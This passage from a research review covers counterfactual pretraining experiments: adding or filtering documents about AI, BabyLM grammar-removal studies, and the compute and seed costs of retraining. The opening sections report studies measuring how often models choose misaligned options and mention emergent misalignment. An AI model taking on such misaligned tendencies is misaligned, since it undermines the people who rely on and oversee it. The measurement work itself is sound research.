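Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight formats, and their error bars show the variation between formats, not between training runs. They could not afford to train with several seeds, and they cite the PolyPythias work as evidence that training is fairly stable. But bias scores varied widely across the PolyPythias runs, and the rate of misaligned answers may behave more like a bias score than like accuracy. Chance probably can't explain differences of 34 and 42 points, but it could explain a difference of 6 points.

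The side effects are subject to the same uncertainty. After post-training, the model with documents about aligned AI averaged 45% on seven general benchmarks, against 49% for the baseline. It scored 11 points lower on two of them, a set of easy science questions and a test of physical common sense. Tice and colleagues suggest that the added text may have disturbed a corpus tuned for such benchmarks, or that the new data order may have mattered, but one run isn't enough to separate these causes.

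The filtering result is better supported, because all four filtered models scored well below the baseline on hazardous knowledge. The released checkpoints suggest that these models come from only two pretraining runs. Still, their scores differed by less than 3 points in each format, while the smallest gap to the baseline was 6 points with the answer options shown and almost 10 without. However, there was only one baseline, and it could have been unusually strong.

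Small differences on the general benchmarks are less reliable. The five models scored between 47% and 54% on LAMBADA, and O'Brien and colleagues give two scores for the unfiltered model, 47.1% in one comparison and 51.9% in another. Their finding that filtering did no visible harm is reasonable if it means there was no large loss, but filtering could still have lowered scores by a point or two.

### What remains after post-training?

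Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, closely following Olmo 3's recipe. The effect of training on documents about aligned AI persisted afterward. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the model trained on those documents chose it 9% of the time.

After post-training, the effect of the documents about misaligned AI reversed, and the model trained on them gave fewer misaligned answers than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure may make a behaviour easier for post-training to target. The reversal could also be due to chance, since there was only one run per condition, but it shows why a result from a pretrained model may not predict the behaviour of the finished assistant. Their post-training was also simpler than that of leading developers.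 It left out reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the model.

The researchers also tested whether the documents had to be present from the start. Some models were given them only in mid-training, and others in an extra billion tokens of training at the end, half of it synthetic. Before post-training, inserting the documents later had a larger effect. After post-training, the model trained on documents about aligned AI throughout chose misaligned options 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model given them at the end, which used about a tenth as much synthetic text. Developers may therefore not need to train from scratch to instil a tendency, but finding out whether existing web text produced one still requires it.

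Whether removing text works may depend on what it is meant to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not from developing general tendencies such as toxicity. Earlier studies found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to manipulate. Tice and colleagues likewise changed behaviour more by adding good examples than by removing discussion of AI. But the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of unsafe examples begins to misbehave much more broadly.

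## What can models trained on a child's amount of text show?

The groups that trained pairs of billion-parameter models could afford only one run per condition. With 100 million words or fewer, researchers can train dozens of models, repeat runs with new seeds, and add the controls that the larger studies lacked. A child learns a first language from a similar amount, so linguists also use these models to test how much grammar a learner can acquire from the input alone.

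### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition to train the best language model on a small, fixed amount of text. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) set budgets of 10 million and 100 million words. The smaller budget is for teams that want a harder test. The larger budget is a generous estimate of what a person needs. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

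The organizers have changed the rules in every round:

| Round | Tracks | Limit on repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10M words, 100M words, free choice of data | none |
| 2024 | 10M words, 100M words, text with images | none |
| 2025 | the 2024 tracks, plus interaction with a teacher model | about 10 |
| 2026 | 10M words, 100M words, multilingual (English, Dutch and Chinese) | about 10 |

In 2023, teams in the two main tracks had to use the official corpora, but they may now choose their own text within the word limit. By Bazin and colleagues' count, conversations with children rose from 11% of the first official corpus to 29% of the second. The rest of the 2025 corpus was mostly children's stories, film subtitles, other dialogue and Simple English Wikipedia. For 2026, the organizers removed toxic text after Trhlik and colleagues found that the corpus contained more of it than BERT's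 training data did.

At first, teams could repeat the text as often as they liked. The organizers justified this by arguing that people also keep learning from speech they remember. But in 2024 the entries that used more compute tended to score higher, which favoured well-funded teams. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) add that no child hears everything hundreds of times. Since 2025, a model may train on at most 100 million words in the smaller track and 1 billion in the others, counting repeats, but the organizers still don't limit compute itself.

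The third round is the latest with published findings. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the most popular approach was curriculum learning, which means ordering the training text, usually from simple to complex. The most effective entries instead changed the architecture or the training objective. One winner was a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked text over several steps. More compute didn't always bring a higher score. Choshen and colleagues note that no entry in the interaction track beat the best text-only models and no entry with images beat the organizers' own baselines, so they dropped both as separate tracks. The fourth round's workshop takes place in Budapest in late October 2026.

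### Removing a construction and testing for it

At this scale, an experimenter can search the whole corpus for a grammatical construction, check the search by hand, delete every example found, and train again. If the new model still learns the construction, it must have learned it from the remaining text. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct evidence, where the learner encounters the form itself, from indirect evidence, where the learner must infer from other sentences that the form is grammatical. Deleting the direct evidence shows how much a model can learn from indirect evidence alone.

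Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) did this for 15 grammatical phenomena in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. They used 2.44 million sentences sampled from English Wikipedia, and their transformer models had about 67 million parameters. For each phenomenon, they wrote a filter, trained models on the text that passed it, and tested those models on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where guessing scores 50%.

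One item contrasts "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" with the same sentence ending in "herself". To get it right, a model must link the pronoun to "adults" rather than to the nearer "Victoria". The filter for this pattern matches sentences where a word like "themselves" follows a subject that contains a relative clause, such as "who left Victoria". Other filters are narrower, such as the one for agreement between "this" or "these" and a noun, which removes such phrases only for nouns that appear in the test. A model that still succeeds has extended the rule to new nouns, but it has seen many examples of the rule with other nouns during training.

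In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment and found that removing the direct evidence generally lowered accuracy only modestly. Patil and colleagues preferred filters that removed too much over filters that removed too little, so the models also lost some sentences that were not direct evidence. This strengthens the finding that models can still learn without direct evidence, but it makes the drops in accuracy harder to interpret, because part of each drop may come from losing those other sentences.

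A modest drop in accuracy also means little if the model trained on unfiltered text had barely learned the phenomenon. Dai and colleagues' models trained on the unfiltered text scored 94% on agreement between determiners and nouns, but 55% on one test of pronouns and 31% on one test of questions. Another weakness is that Patil and colleagues' code did not fix the starting weights, so a filtered model and an unfiltered one differ in seed as well as in data.

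### "A beautiful five days"

In English, "a" normally goes with a singular noun, yet people say "a beautiful five days". Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied how models learn this pattern of article, adjective, numeral and plural noun. They trained each model three times with different seeds, for at most 20 passes through the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. To find the pattern in the corpus, they searched text labelled with parts of speech, refining the search against examples they had checked by hand until it found 17 of the last 18. The search found 2,448 cases, about 0.02% of the utterances in the corpus.

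The test used 2,027 phrases in sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable, none of which appeared in the training text. Each phrase had four corrupted versions. One swapped the adjective and numeral ("a five beautiful days"), and the others left out the article, the adjective or the numeral. A model got an item right only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four. The score compares the model's probability for the phrase with what the frequencies of its words alone would predict:

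score = (log-probability from the model − log-probability from word frequencies) ÷ length of the phrase

Misra and Mahowald recalculated the word frequencies for each altered corpus, so a model's score couldn't rise or fall merely because an intervention had made some words rarer.

Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% of the items right. After the researchers deleted all 2,448 cases and replaced them with other text from the corpus, accuracy fell to 47%. They calculated chance as 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin flips. A fairer baseline is 20%, because a model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first that often. The 47% accuracy is still far above that. Models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0%.

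Three further checks support the result:

- **Missed examples.** The search may have overlooked some cases. To find out whether a few hundred leftovers could matter, the researchers replaced 300 of the detected cases with an ungrammatical word order and trained again. They did this separately for two such orders. If 300 examples were enough to teach a pattern, the models should have scored higher on the ungrammatical order, but the scores hardly changed.
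- **An arbitrary word order.** Models trained on "five beautiful a days" in place of the real pattern got only 37% of the matching items right. The models that had never encountered the real pattern did better on it than these models did on an order they had been trained on.
- **Unsuitable adjectives.** People reject "a blue five pencils". The models shared this preference even when the training text contained none of the detected cases.

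The researchers then looked for the source of the indirect evidence by removing related phrases as well. The table shows how much each removal lowered the score of the correct phrases, compared with removing only the construction.

| Also removed | Example | Cases in the corpus | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern after another determiner | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | almost none |
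| "A few", "a couple" and similar with plural nouns | "a few plums" | 55,373 | large |
| The row above, plus plural measurements treated as singular | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | large |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numerals equally common after "a" | | 571,874 | large |
| Random text without any of these | | 571,874 | small |

Removing text at random did much less damage than the largest intervention, even though it took out as much text, so losing text in general can't explain the large effects. The result in the row on adjectives and numerals could have a simpler explanation. In ordinary text, adjectives follow "a" about 15 times as often as numerals do, and a model that had learned only this would already give "a beautiful five days" a higher probability than "a five beautiful days". That intervention also affected the models that count word sequences, while the others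 hardly affected them. The better evidence for a grammatical generalization is therefore the effect of phrases such as "a few plums" and "6 months is a long time", which treat a plural quantity as one unit.

This experiment measured only how probable the correct phrases were, so it doesn't show whether the models stopped preferring them to the corrupted ones. Removing the related phrases had much less effect when the original 2,448 cases stayed in the corpus.

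In a final experiment, Misra and Mahowald kept only half of the cases. Models generally learned the construction better when that half contained many different adjectives and nouns than when it repeated the same few. Varying the numerals made little difference.

### Finding the evidence without a hypothesis

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might matter. Dai and colleagues instead used influence functions, which estimate from a finished model how much each training sentence contributed to a chosen behaviour. For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena, they ranked the whole corpus, set aside the direct evidence, and took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text. They trained new models without those sentences, keeping the starting weights and data order of the original runs.

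Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This was true for all 15 phenomena and all five sets of starting weights, and the median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences that shared many words with the test items lowered accuracy less. The influential sentences often contained part of the tested structure. For example, one for the "themselves" test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the pronoun and its subject but no relative clause between them.

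Rosser and Lee often found no such advantage over random removal for broad behaviours in Olmo 3, but a grammatical rule may depend on fewer sentences. Dai and colleagues' method also makes a large effect more likely. They selected sentences for their influence on test items built from the same templates as the items they later used for scoring, and the largest drops in accuracy were mostly on phenomena the models had barely learned. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect quirks of the templates. They also didn't check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed.

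Each of the study's 270 models was trained on a single Nvidia H100 processor, with some text removed from the training data. Training them all took about 5,700 GPU-hours, less than a third of what Tice and colleagues report for one full training run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

### What follows for human learners?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear is consistent with many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same one, so they must be born with constraints that rule out the others. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. A language model starts without built-in grammar. If it learns a rule from the amount of language a child hears, then that amount is enough for a general-purpose learner to learn that rule.

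A larger model would weaken the conclusion because, as Misra and Mahowald point out, a model that has processed far more text than any person could may have memorized what a child would have to infer. Wilcox and colleagues make the general case for models trained on human amounts of text in *Bigger Is Not Always Better* (2025). They conclude from the first BabyLM round that such models can learn robust linguistic generalizations, but not yet by mechanisms plausible for people. The experiments are therefore evidence of what a learner could do with the input, but only weak evidence of what children do.

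A second, more disputed argument for small models is that their predictions match people's reading times better than larger models' do. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) notes that larger models match brain recordings better, and reports that their internal layers match both kinds of data better than earlier work suggested.

Bazin and colleagues object that the models don't learn well enough to refute Chomsky's argument. The best BabyLM entry in their comparison, GPT-BERT, scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and the majority answer of a group scores 96%. The gap is wider on the rare constructions that the argument is about. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a benchmark of these constructions and was barely above chance at forming questions. Training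 on more text, up to 50 million words, did not help with questions.

They also doubt that the training resembles childhood. Ten passes through 100 million words is far more exposure than a child gets. The researchers who build these corpora don't agree on what a realistic one contains. Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's text was speech to children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model that was itself trained on far more language than a child gets.

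GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. In another study, models trained on child-oriented text did better than those trained on Wikipedia. In their critique, Bazin and colleagues find no consistent pattern across kinds of text, and infer that the models and children learn in different ways, because a good model of a child should respond to a child's input.

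That inference is weaker than their point about scores. Many of the comparisons are between studies that used different architectures and tests, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much child-directed speech matters even for children. Removing phrases like "a few plums" from the input did change what Misra and Mahowald's models learned, so models clearly respond to some differences in their input.

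Bazin and colleagues claim only that current models haven't shown that grammar can be learned without innate constraints, not that it can't be. Both removal experiments are compatible with this claim, because a model can extend what it knows to one unseen construction and still fail at forming questions. Dai and colleagues also list several studies in which generalization was weak or failed. At this scale, a failure is less informative about a rule than a success, because it may only mean that the architecture was wrong for that rule.

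### What follows for much larger models?

The small corpus is a weakness for claims about frontier models because some abilities don't appear at this scale, so removing training text can't show where they come from. The BabyLM organizers considered using plain prompts instead of tests that require fine-tuning, but concluded that models trained on so little text don't reliably develop the ability to learn from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attention heads needed for this ability developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Their own 120-million-parameter baseline processed about 1.6 billion.

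Even when a small model has the same ability as a large one, the two may have learned it differently. At the rate found in the BabyLM corpus, a trillion words would contain about 24 million phrases like "a beautiful five days". Related phrases made much less difference to Misra and Mahowald's models when even 2,448 direct examples were available, so they may make little difference to a model trained on millions. The experiment shows that a model can learn the construction indirectly, but not that GPT-2 XL or Llama 2 7B, which scored 78% and 83% on the same phrases, did so.

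Dai and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether the same training text matters to models of different sizes. One study found that changes to the training data have correlated effects on small and large models. Another found that the text that most influences larger models shares fewer words with the test items, which suggests that larger models generalize more abstractly. Small models can also be sensitive to training settings.

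The kind of content removed probably matters as much as the size of the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that did not recover hazardous facts from the biology text left in their training data. Evidence for a grammatical rule appears in many constructions, while a specific fact may occur in only a few documents.

Repeating the removal on a frontier model's corpus would be hard even with unlimited compute, because the search would miss too many examples. A search that misses one case in 18 leaves fewer than 150 examples in the BabyLM corpus but would leave more than a million in a trillion words.

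## What does a counterfactual training experiment cost?

Dai and colleagues trained each of their small models in about 21 H100 GPU-hours, while one full run of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 20,000. Most of this difference comes from the size of the models and the amount of text they processed. Training compute can be estimated from model size and amount of text with a simple rule.

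### Six operations per parameter per token

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For each token, making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, because the network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total.

To learn from the prediction, the training program works backward through the layers from the loss. At each layer, it calculates how the loss would change if the layer's inputs changed, which it needs to continue to the layer before. It also calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed, which the optimizer needs for its update. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter. Together with the prediction, that makes six:

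training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training Pythia 12B on 300 billion tokens takes 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. The optimizer's arithmetic adds very little because it updates the parameters only once per batch, which in Pythia is every 2 million tokens.

The rule is approximate. It misses the work attention does in comparing each token with earlier ones, because these comparisons involve no parameters. With Pythia's 2,048-token sequences, they add at most about 7% to the work in the 12B model's layers, but up to two thirds in the 70M model, whose layers are much narrower. The rule also counts the table that turns input tokens into numbers, which has many parameters but needs no arithmetic because the program only looks up a row. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) keep the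 factor at exactly six by adding an allowance for attention and leaving out the input table. They also fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its parameters and data, and found that how they counted parameters made little difference to the fit.

### Pythia's GPU-hours

Biderman and colleagues calculated Pythia's GPU-hours from the time per training step, the number of steps and the number of processors. The table lists these GPU-hours next to the compute predicted by the rule. The last column is for ten runs, enough for two conditions with five seeds each.

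| Model | Compute by the rule (FLOP) | A100-hours, one run | A100-hours, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 510 | 5,100 |
| 160M | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 1,030 | 10,300 |
| 410M | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 25,400 |
| 1.0B | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 4,830 | 48,300 |
| 1.4B | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 7,120 | 71,200 |
| 2.8B | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 14,240 | 142,400 |
| 6.9B | 1.2 × 10²² | 33,500 | 335,000 |
| 12B | 2.2 × 10²² | 72,300 | 723,000 |
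| All eight | 4.5 × 10²² | 136,070 | 1,360,700 |

Dividing a run's total compute by its GPU-hours gives the average speed of each GPU. During the 12B run, each A100 performed about 83 trillion operations per second, roughly 27% of its peak of 312 trillion. This percentage is called utilization. Across the eight model sizes, the speed stayed between about 70 and 100 trillion operations per second, so GPU-hours grow roughly in proportion to parameters when every model trains on the same amount of text.

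The project's total of 544,280 A100-hours is the figure for one suite multiplied by four, to cover two datasets and two rounds of training. The true total is probably higher, because EleutherAI greatly increased throughput before the second round by adding a faster attention implementation. If the hours in the table come from that round, the first round must have taken longer.

Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 seeds would cost $10 million. That works out to about $2.94 per A100-hour if they meant all eight model sizes on one version of the Pile (3.4 million hours), or about $1.47 if they meant both versions (6.8 million hours).

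### The price of a design

The number of runs in an experiment grows quickly, because every condition needs every seed at every size:

total cost = sum over model sizes of (conditions × seeds × cost of one run)

An experiment with two conditions and five seeds per condition takes 25,400 A100-hours at 410M parameters and 723,000 at 12B. At the two prices above, it costs about $37,000 to $75,000 at 410M and $1.1 million to $2.1 million at 12B. Adding a third condition, such as removing random documents to match a filter, raises these totals by half, to 38,100 A100-hours at 410M and about 1.08 million at 12B.

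The largest models use most of the compute in any design that covers the whole suite. The 6.9B and 12B models account for 78% of the GPU-hours, and the five models up to 1.4B for 12%. This explains why the PolyPythias runs stop at 410M. At the rates in the table, nine extra seeds at 70M, 160M and 410M take about 36,700 A100-hours, half as much as a single 12B run.

### How many seeds are enough?

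Whether five seeds are enough depends on the size of the effect compared with the variation between seeds. Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means that an effect of the expected size would produce a statistically significant result 80% of the time, while an intervention that does nothing would produce one 5% of the time.

If scores have a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard deviation of σ × √(2/n). To meet both targets, the effect must be about 2.8 times as large as that. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. Solving for n gives

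runs per condition ≈ 2 × 2.8² × (σ ÷ effect)² ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ effect)²

The table shows what is needed to detect effects of different sizes, assuming that accuracy on a benchmark varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The third column corrects the approximation because researchers must estimate the standard deviation from the same runs, and the last two columns use the corrected number.

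| True effect | Runs per condition, approximate | Runs per condition, corrected | A100-hours at 410M | A100-hours at 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 6 | 30,480 | 867,600 |
| 1 point | 16 | 17 | 86,360 | 2.5 million |
| 0.5 points | 64 | 64 | 325,120 | 9.3 million |

With five seeds per condition, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 2 points or more, which is twice the standard deviation across seeds. Detecting an effect half that size takes about four times as many runs. For a 12B-parameter model, detecting a 1-point effect would take over four times the GPU-hours of the entire Pythia project.

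The approximation is least accurate for small experiments. Four runs per condition would detect the 2-point effect only about 65% of the time. The standard deviation is also hard to estimate from a few runs. If five runs give an estimate of 1 point, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 points, and the required number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation. The calculation also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and one failed run can violate that assumption.

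Testing many outcomes further raises the number of runs needed. Someone who checks 20 unrelated benchmarks at the 5% level should expect one false alarm if the intervention does nothing. The usual correction is to divide the 5% by 20, which raises the 16 in the formula to about 30.

Researchers can sometimes manage with fewer runs by using the same seeds in both conditions and comparing the runs pair by pair. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of two runs that share a seed, then

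pairs needed ≈ 16 × (1 − ρ) × (σ ÷ effect)²

If a seed that gives a high score in one condition also tends to give a high score in the other, much of the variation between seeds cancels out. With ρ = 0.75 and an effect of one standard deviation, the formula gives 4 pairs instead of 16 runs per condition, though the correction for small samples raises this to 6 or 7. If ρ is zero, sharing seeds does not reduce the number of runs needed.

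The correlation between paired runs is likely to be highest when the intervention leaves most of the run unchanged, as when Wei and colleagues inserted passages without moving the rest of the text. If researchers deduplicate and reshuffle the corpus, the two runs share only their starting weights. Replaying from a shared checkpoint should give a higher correlation than training from scratch, because the runs also share their earlier training. But small differences can grow during training, so researchers need a few pilot pairs to measure how much sharing seeds helps.

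### What the same runs cost on newer processors

GPU-hours are comparable only between runs on the same type of processor. According to Ai2, pretraining the 275M model in the newer Olmicro suite takes about a day on eight Nvidia B300s, or 192 GPU-hours. The rule gives about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for that run, slightly less than for Pythia 410M, which took 2,540 A100-hours. One B300-hour therefore did about as much computation as 13 A100-hours, partly because the chip is faster and partly because newer training programs use more of its capacity.

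Training the 2.7B model takes about a week on 128 B300s, or about 21,500 GPU-hours. It has about ten times as many parameters as the smallest model but takes 112 times as many GPU-hours, because Ai2 also increased the amount of text in proportion to size. In such a suite, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, whereas in Pythia it grows in proportion to size. Ten runs of the smallest model would take ten days on one eight-processor machine, and ten runs of the largest would take ten weeks on sixteen such machines. Ai2 doesn't give a price, but at an assumed $5 per B300-hour, one run would cost about $1,000 at 275M and $108,000 at 2.7B.

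For the H100, there are published prices to work from. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

These estimates assume $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, and Ettinger and colleagues report a utilization of 41% for Olmo 3 32B. At that utilization and $2 per hour, a run with the compute of Pythia 12B would take about 15,000 H100-hours and cost $30,000. A research group may not reach 41%. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100-hours for a run with a similar amount of compute, which implies a utilization of about 32% and a cost of about $40,000. Two conditions with five seeds each would therefore cost $300,000 to $400,000 at this scale, much less than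 in 2023 but still beyond most research grants.

Current models train on far more text, which cancels much of the saving. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the evaluation of the first Think model. At $2 per H100-hour, that is $2.75 million. About 47 days went to pretraining, mid-training and long-context extension, and the other nine to post-training.

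Their account also shows that the real run was slower than planned. At 1,960 tokens per second on each processor, 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 780,000 H100-hours. Pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 processors and 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 H100-hours, a quarter more, because of crashes and other engineering problems. Two such runs, one per condition with a single seed, would cost nearly $4 million. For the 7B model, the measured speed implies about 214,000 H100-hours and $430,000 per run, before any interruptions.

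### What a university group can run

One machine with eight GPUs provides about 70,000 GPU-hours a year if it runs continuously. With A100s, that is slightly too little for one run of Pythia 12B, but enough for 27 runs at 410M. In the example above, a group with this machine could detect a 2-point effect at 410M within half a year, but would need about five years to detect a half-point effect. A machine with eight B300s could pretrain Olmicro 275M every day or the 2.7B model about three times a year.

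Experiments on corpora as small as BabyLM's are quite affordable. At $2 per hour, training all 270 of Dai and colleagues' models would cost about $11,000. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports training a model of about 2 billion parameters on consumer graphics cards (RTX 5090s) for under $5,090. Ten runs at that price would cost about $50,000, so a small laboratory could plausibly pay for a repeated experiment with models above a billion parameters.

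Shared machines can raise the limit for some groups. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a B300 cluster for open research, funded by a $152 million award from Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation. Ai2 uses the cluster to train models that it publishes with their data and checkpoints, so most outside researchers will benefit from those models rather than from processor time for their own retraining.

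### What the estimate leaves out

All these figures are for experiments in which the researchers already know which hyperparameters to use. When they change the training data, they can usually keep the published ones. Testing a change to the architecture takes more compute because the change may also shift the best learning rate, and a comparison at the old settings could then make a good design look bad. Researchers therefore need to run a separate hyperparameter search for each condition.

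Small models need the longest hyperparameter searches. Lourie and colleagues tried different numbers of hyperparameter settings at each model size. They could not recover a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 settings. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Training 256 models is practical at 4 million parameters, where each takes under an hour on one processor, but 256 runs of Pythia 410M would take 650,000 A100-hours.

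Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher would need about 37 random attempts at the smaller size and 10 at the larger to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such setting.

Failed runs and evaluation add to the compute an experiment uses. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, examined the logs of Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model from the research lab Kyutai. The final training runs used less than 4% of the compute. Debugging and failed runs used almost 14%, and the ablation studies and safety analyses in Moshi's paper used 11%. Ablation studies remove or change one component at a time, so they are the closest of these categories to counterfactual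 training experiments. In a separate breakdown of time within runs, periodic evaluation took 7.2%.

These shares are for one unusually novel project. Developing Moshi's main model cost about 40 times as much as its final training run, but the ratio was only about 6.5 for the more conventional language model it started from. Retraining Pythia with altered data should have less overhead than either, since EleutherAI has already tuned the training recipe. The new parts are the intervention and the code that applies it, and researchers can test both on short runs before a full one.

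The compute and time needed for evaluation depend heavily on the question being studied. A prediction takes two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. Biderman and colleagues' memorization test used only the start of each training sequence, so it needed about 1% as many operations as a training run. It probably took more than 1% of the time, because generating text one token at a time uses processors inefficiently. Reasoning models take longer to evaluate because they produce much longer answers. In the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 32B Think, training took 36 hours, and evaluating, merging and checking the checkpoints took another 12.

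Storage can also become a problem. At two bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of a 12B model takes 24 gigabytes, and 154 of them take 3.7 terabytes. Saving the optimizer's state for exact replay typically adds 12 bytes per parameter, which brings one run to about 26 terabytes and ten runs to 260.

### Developers spend more on experiments than on final runs

The published cost of a model usually covers only its final run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) also counts the GPU-hours used to develop Olmo 3. The final runs for both sizes and all the variants studied took 1.49 million GPU-hours. Development, including hyperparameter searches, failed runs and tests of different data, took 6.85 million, or 82.2% of the total. At $2 per hour, the total comes to about $16.7 million, six times the $2.75 million quoted for the 32B model. This excludes another 4.9 million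 hours that Ai2 used to generate training data on a different type of processor.

Development's share was lowest for pretraining, at 68.5%, because the final pretraining runs were so long. It reached 97.5% for mid-training and 97.1% for DPO, where each run is short and Ai2 could try many versions. In an earlier count that focused on pretraining, Morrison and other colleagues put development's share at about half. They attribute the increase to the larger number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

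Commercial developers show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final runs of released models:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

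The exact percentages are uncertain. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock market listing documents, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from published or inferred compute. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's figure, and its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Epoch AI, the research institute that published both analyses, relied on press reports of documents shown to investors for its OpenAI figures. These included projections for the last quarter of the year, and Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. Even allowing for large errors, final runs remain a minority of spending at all three companies.

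The remainder includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments in the sense used here. The percentages measure money rather than operations, and Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use processors less efficiently than final runs do. Still, developers clearly pay for many training comparisons, and outsiders rarely see the results. Ai2 argues that publishing such work lets other laboratories avoid repeating it.

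Repeating a final training run is expensive even for a large research budget. Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4.5 is 40,000 H100s for 90 days, or about $173 million at $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, training it again with one change would have cost more than the whole award for Ai2's shared cluster.

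## How can the same question be answered with less training?

When an intervention changes only a small part of the data, such as documents about national capitals, a second complete training run uses nearly all its compute to process the same text again. Researchers can avoid much of this repetition by resuming from a checkpoint, putting several experiments into one run, comparing text that a model trained on with text it didn't, or testing data only at the end of training. Each of these methods relies on an assumption that isn't needed when both models are trained from scratch.

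### Replaying one stretch of training

Nadkarni and colleagues turn replay into a general recipe, and their pronoun experiment on OLMo 2 is one use of it:

1. Choose test items on which the model shows the behaviour at some checkpoint, such as facts it has just learned.
2. Search the stretch of training text before that checkpoint for documents that may be responsible.
3. Edit or replace those documents, go back to the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, restore the optimizer's state, and train through the altered text.
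4. Test the new model on the chosen items and compare it with a replay of the original text.

For the 1B model, each replay took 500 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, whereas Ai2 pretrained that model on 4 trillion. At the training speed Bordt and Pawelczyk report for the same architecture, a replay takes about 14 H100-hours and full pretraining about 55,000. Nadkarni and colleagues first retrained the model for 10,000 steps because they wanted checkpoints closer together than the published ones. This retraining takes about 290 H100-hours and is needed only once.

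The experiments on facts used only those that the model first got right at the end of the stretch and kept getting right at later checkpoints, which reduces the risk of counting lucky guesses. Replacing the documents that contained both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", left much of the knowledge in place. Replacing every document that mentioned either half lowered accuracy to the level of always guessing the most common answer, but this meant replacing 17% to 44% of all documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% for the narrower edit. The model therefore learned the facts from text that mentioned at least one half, but an edit this broad can't show which parts of that text mattered.

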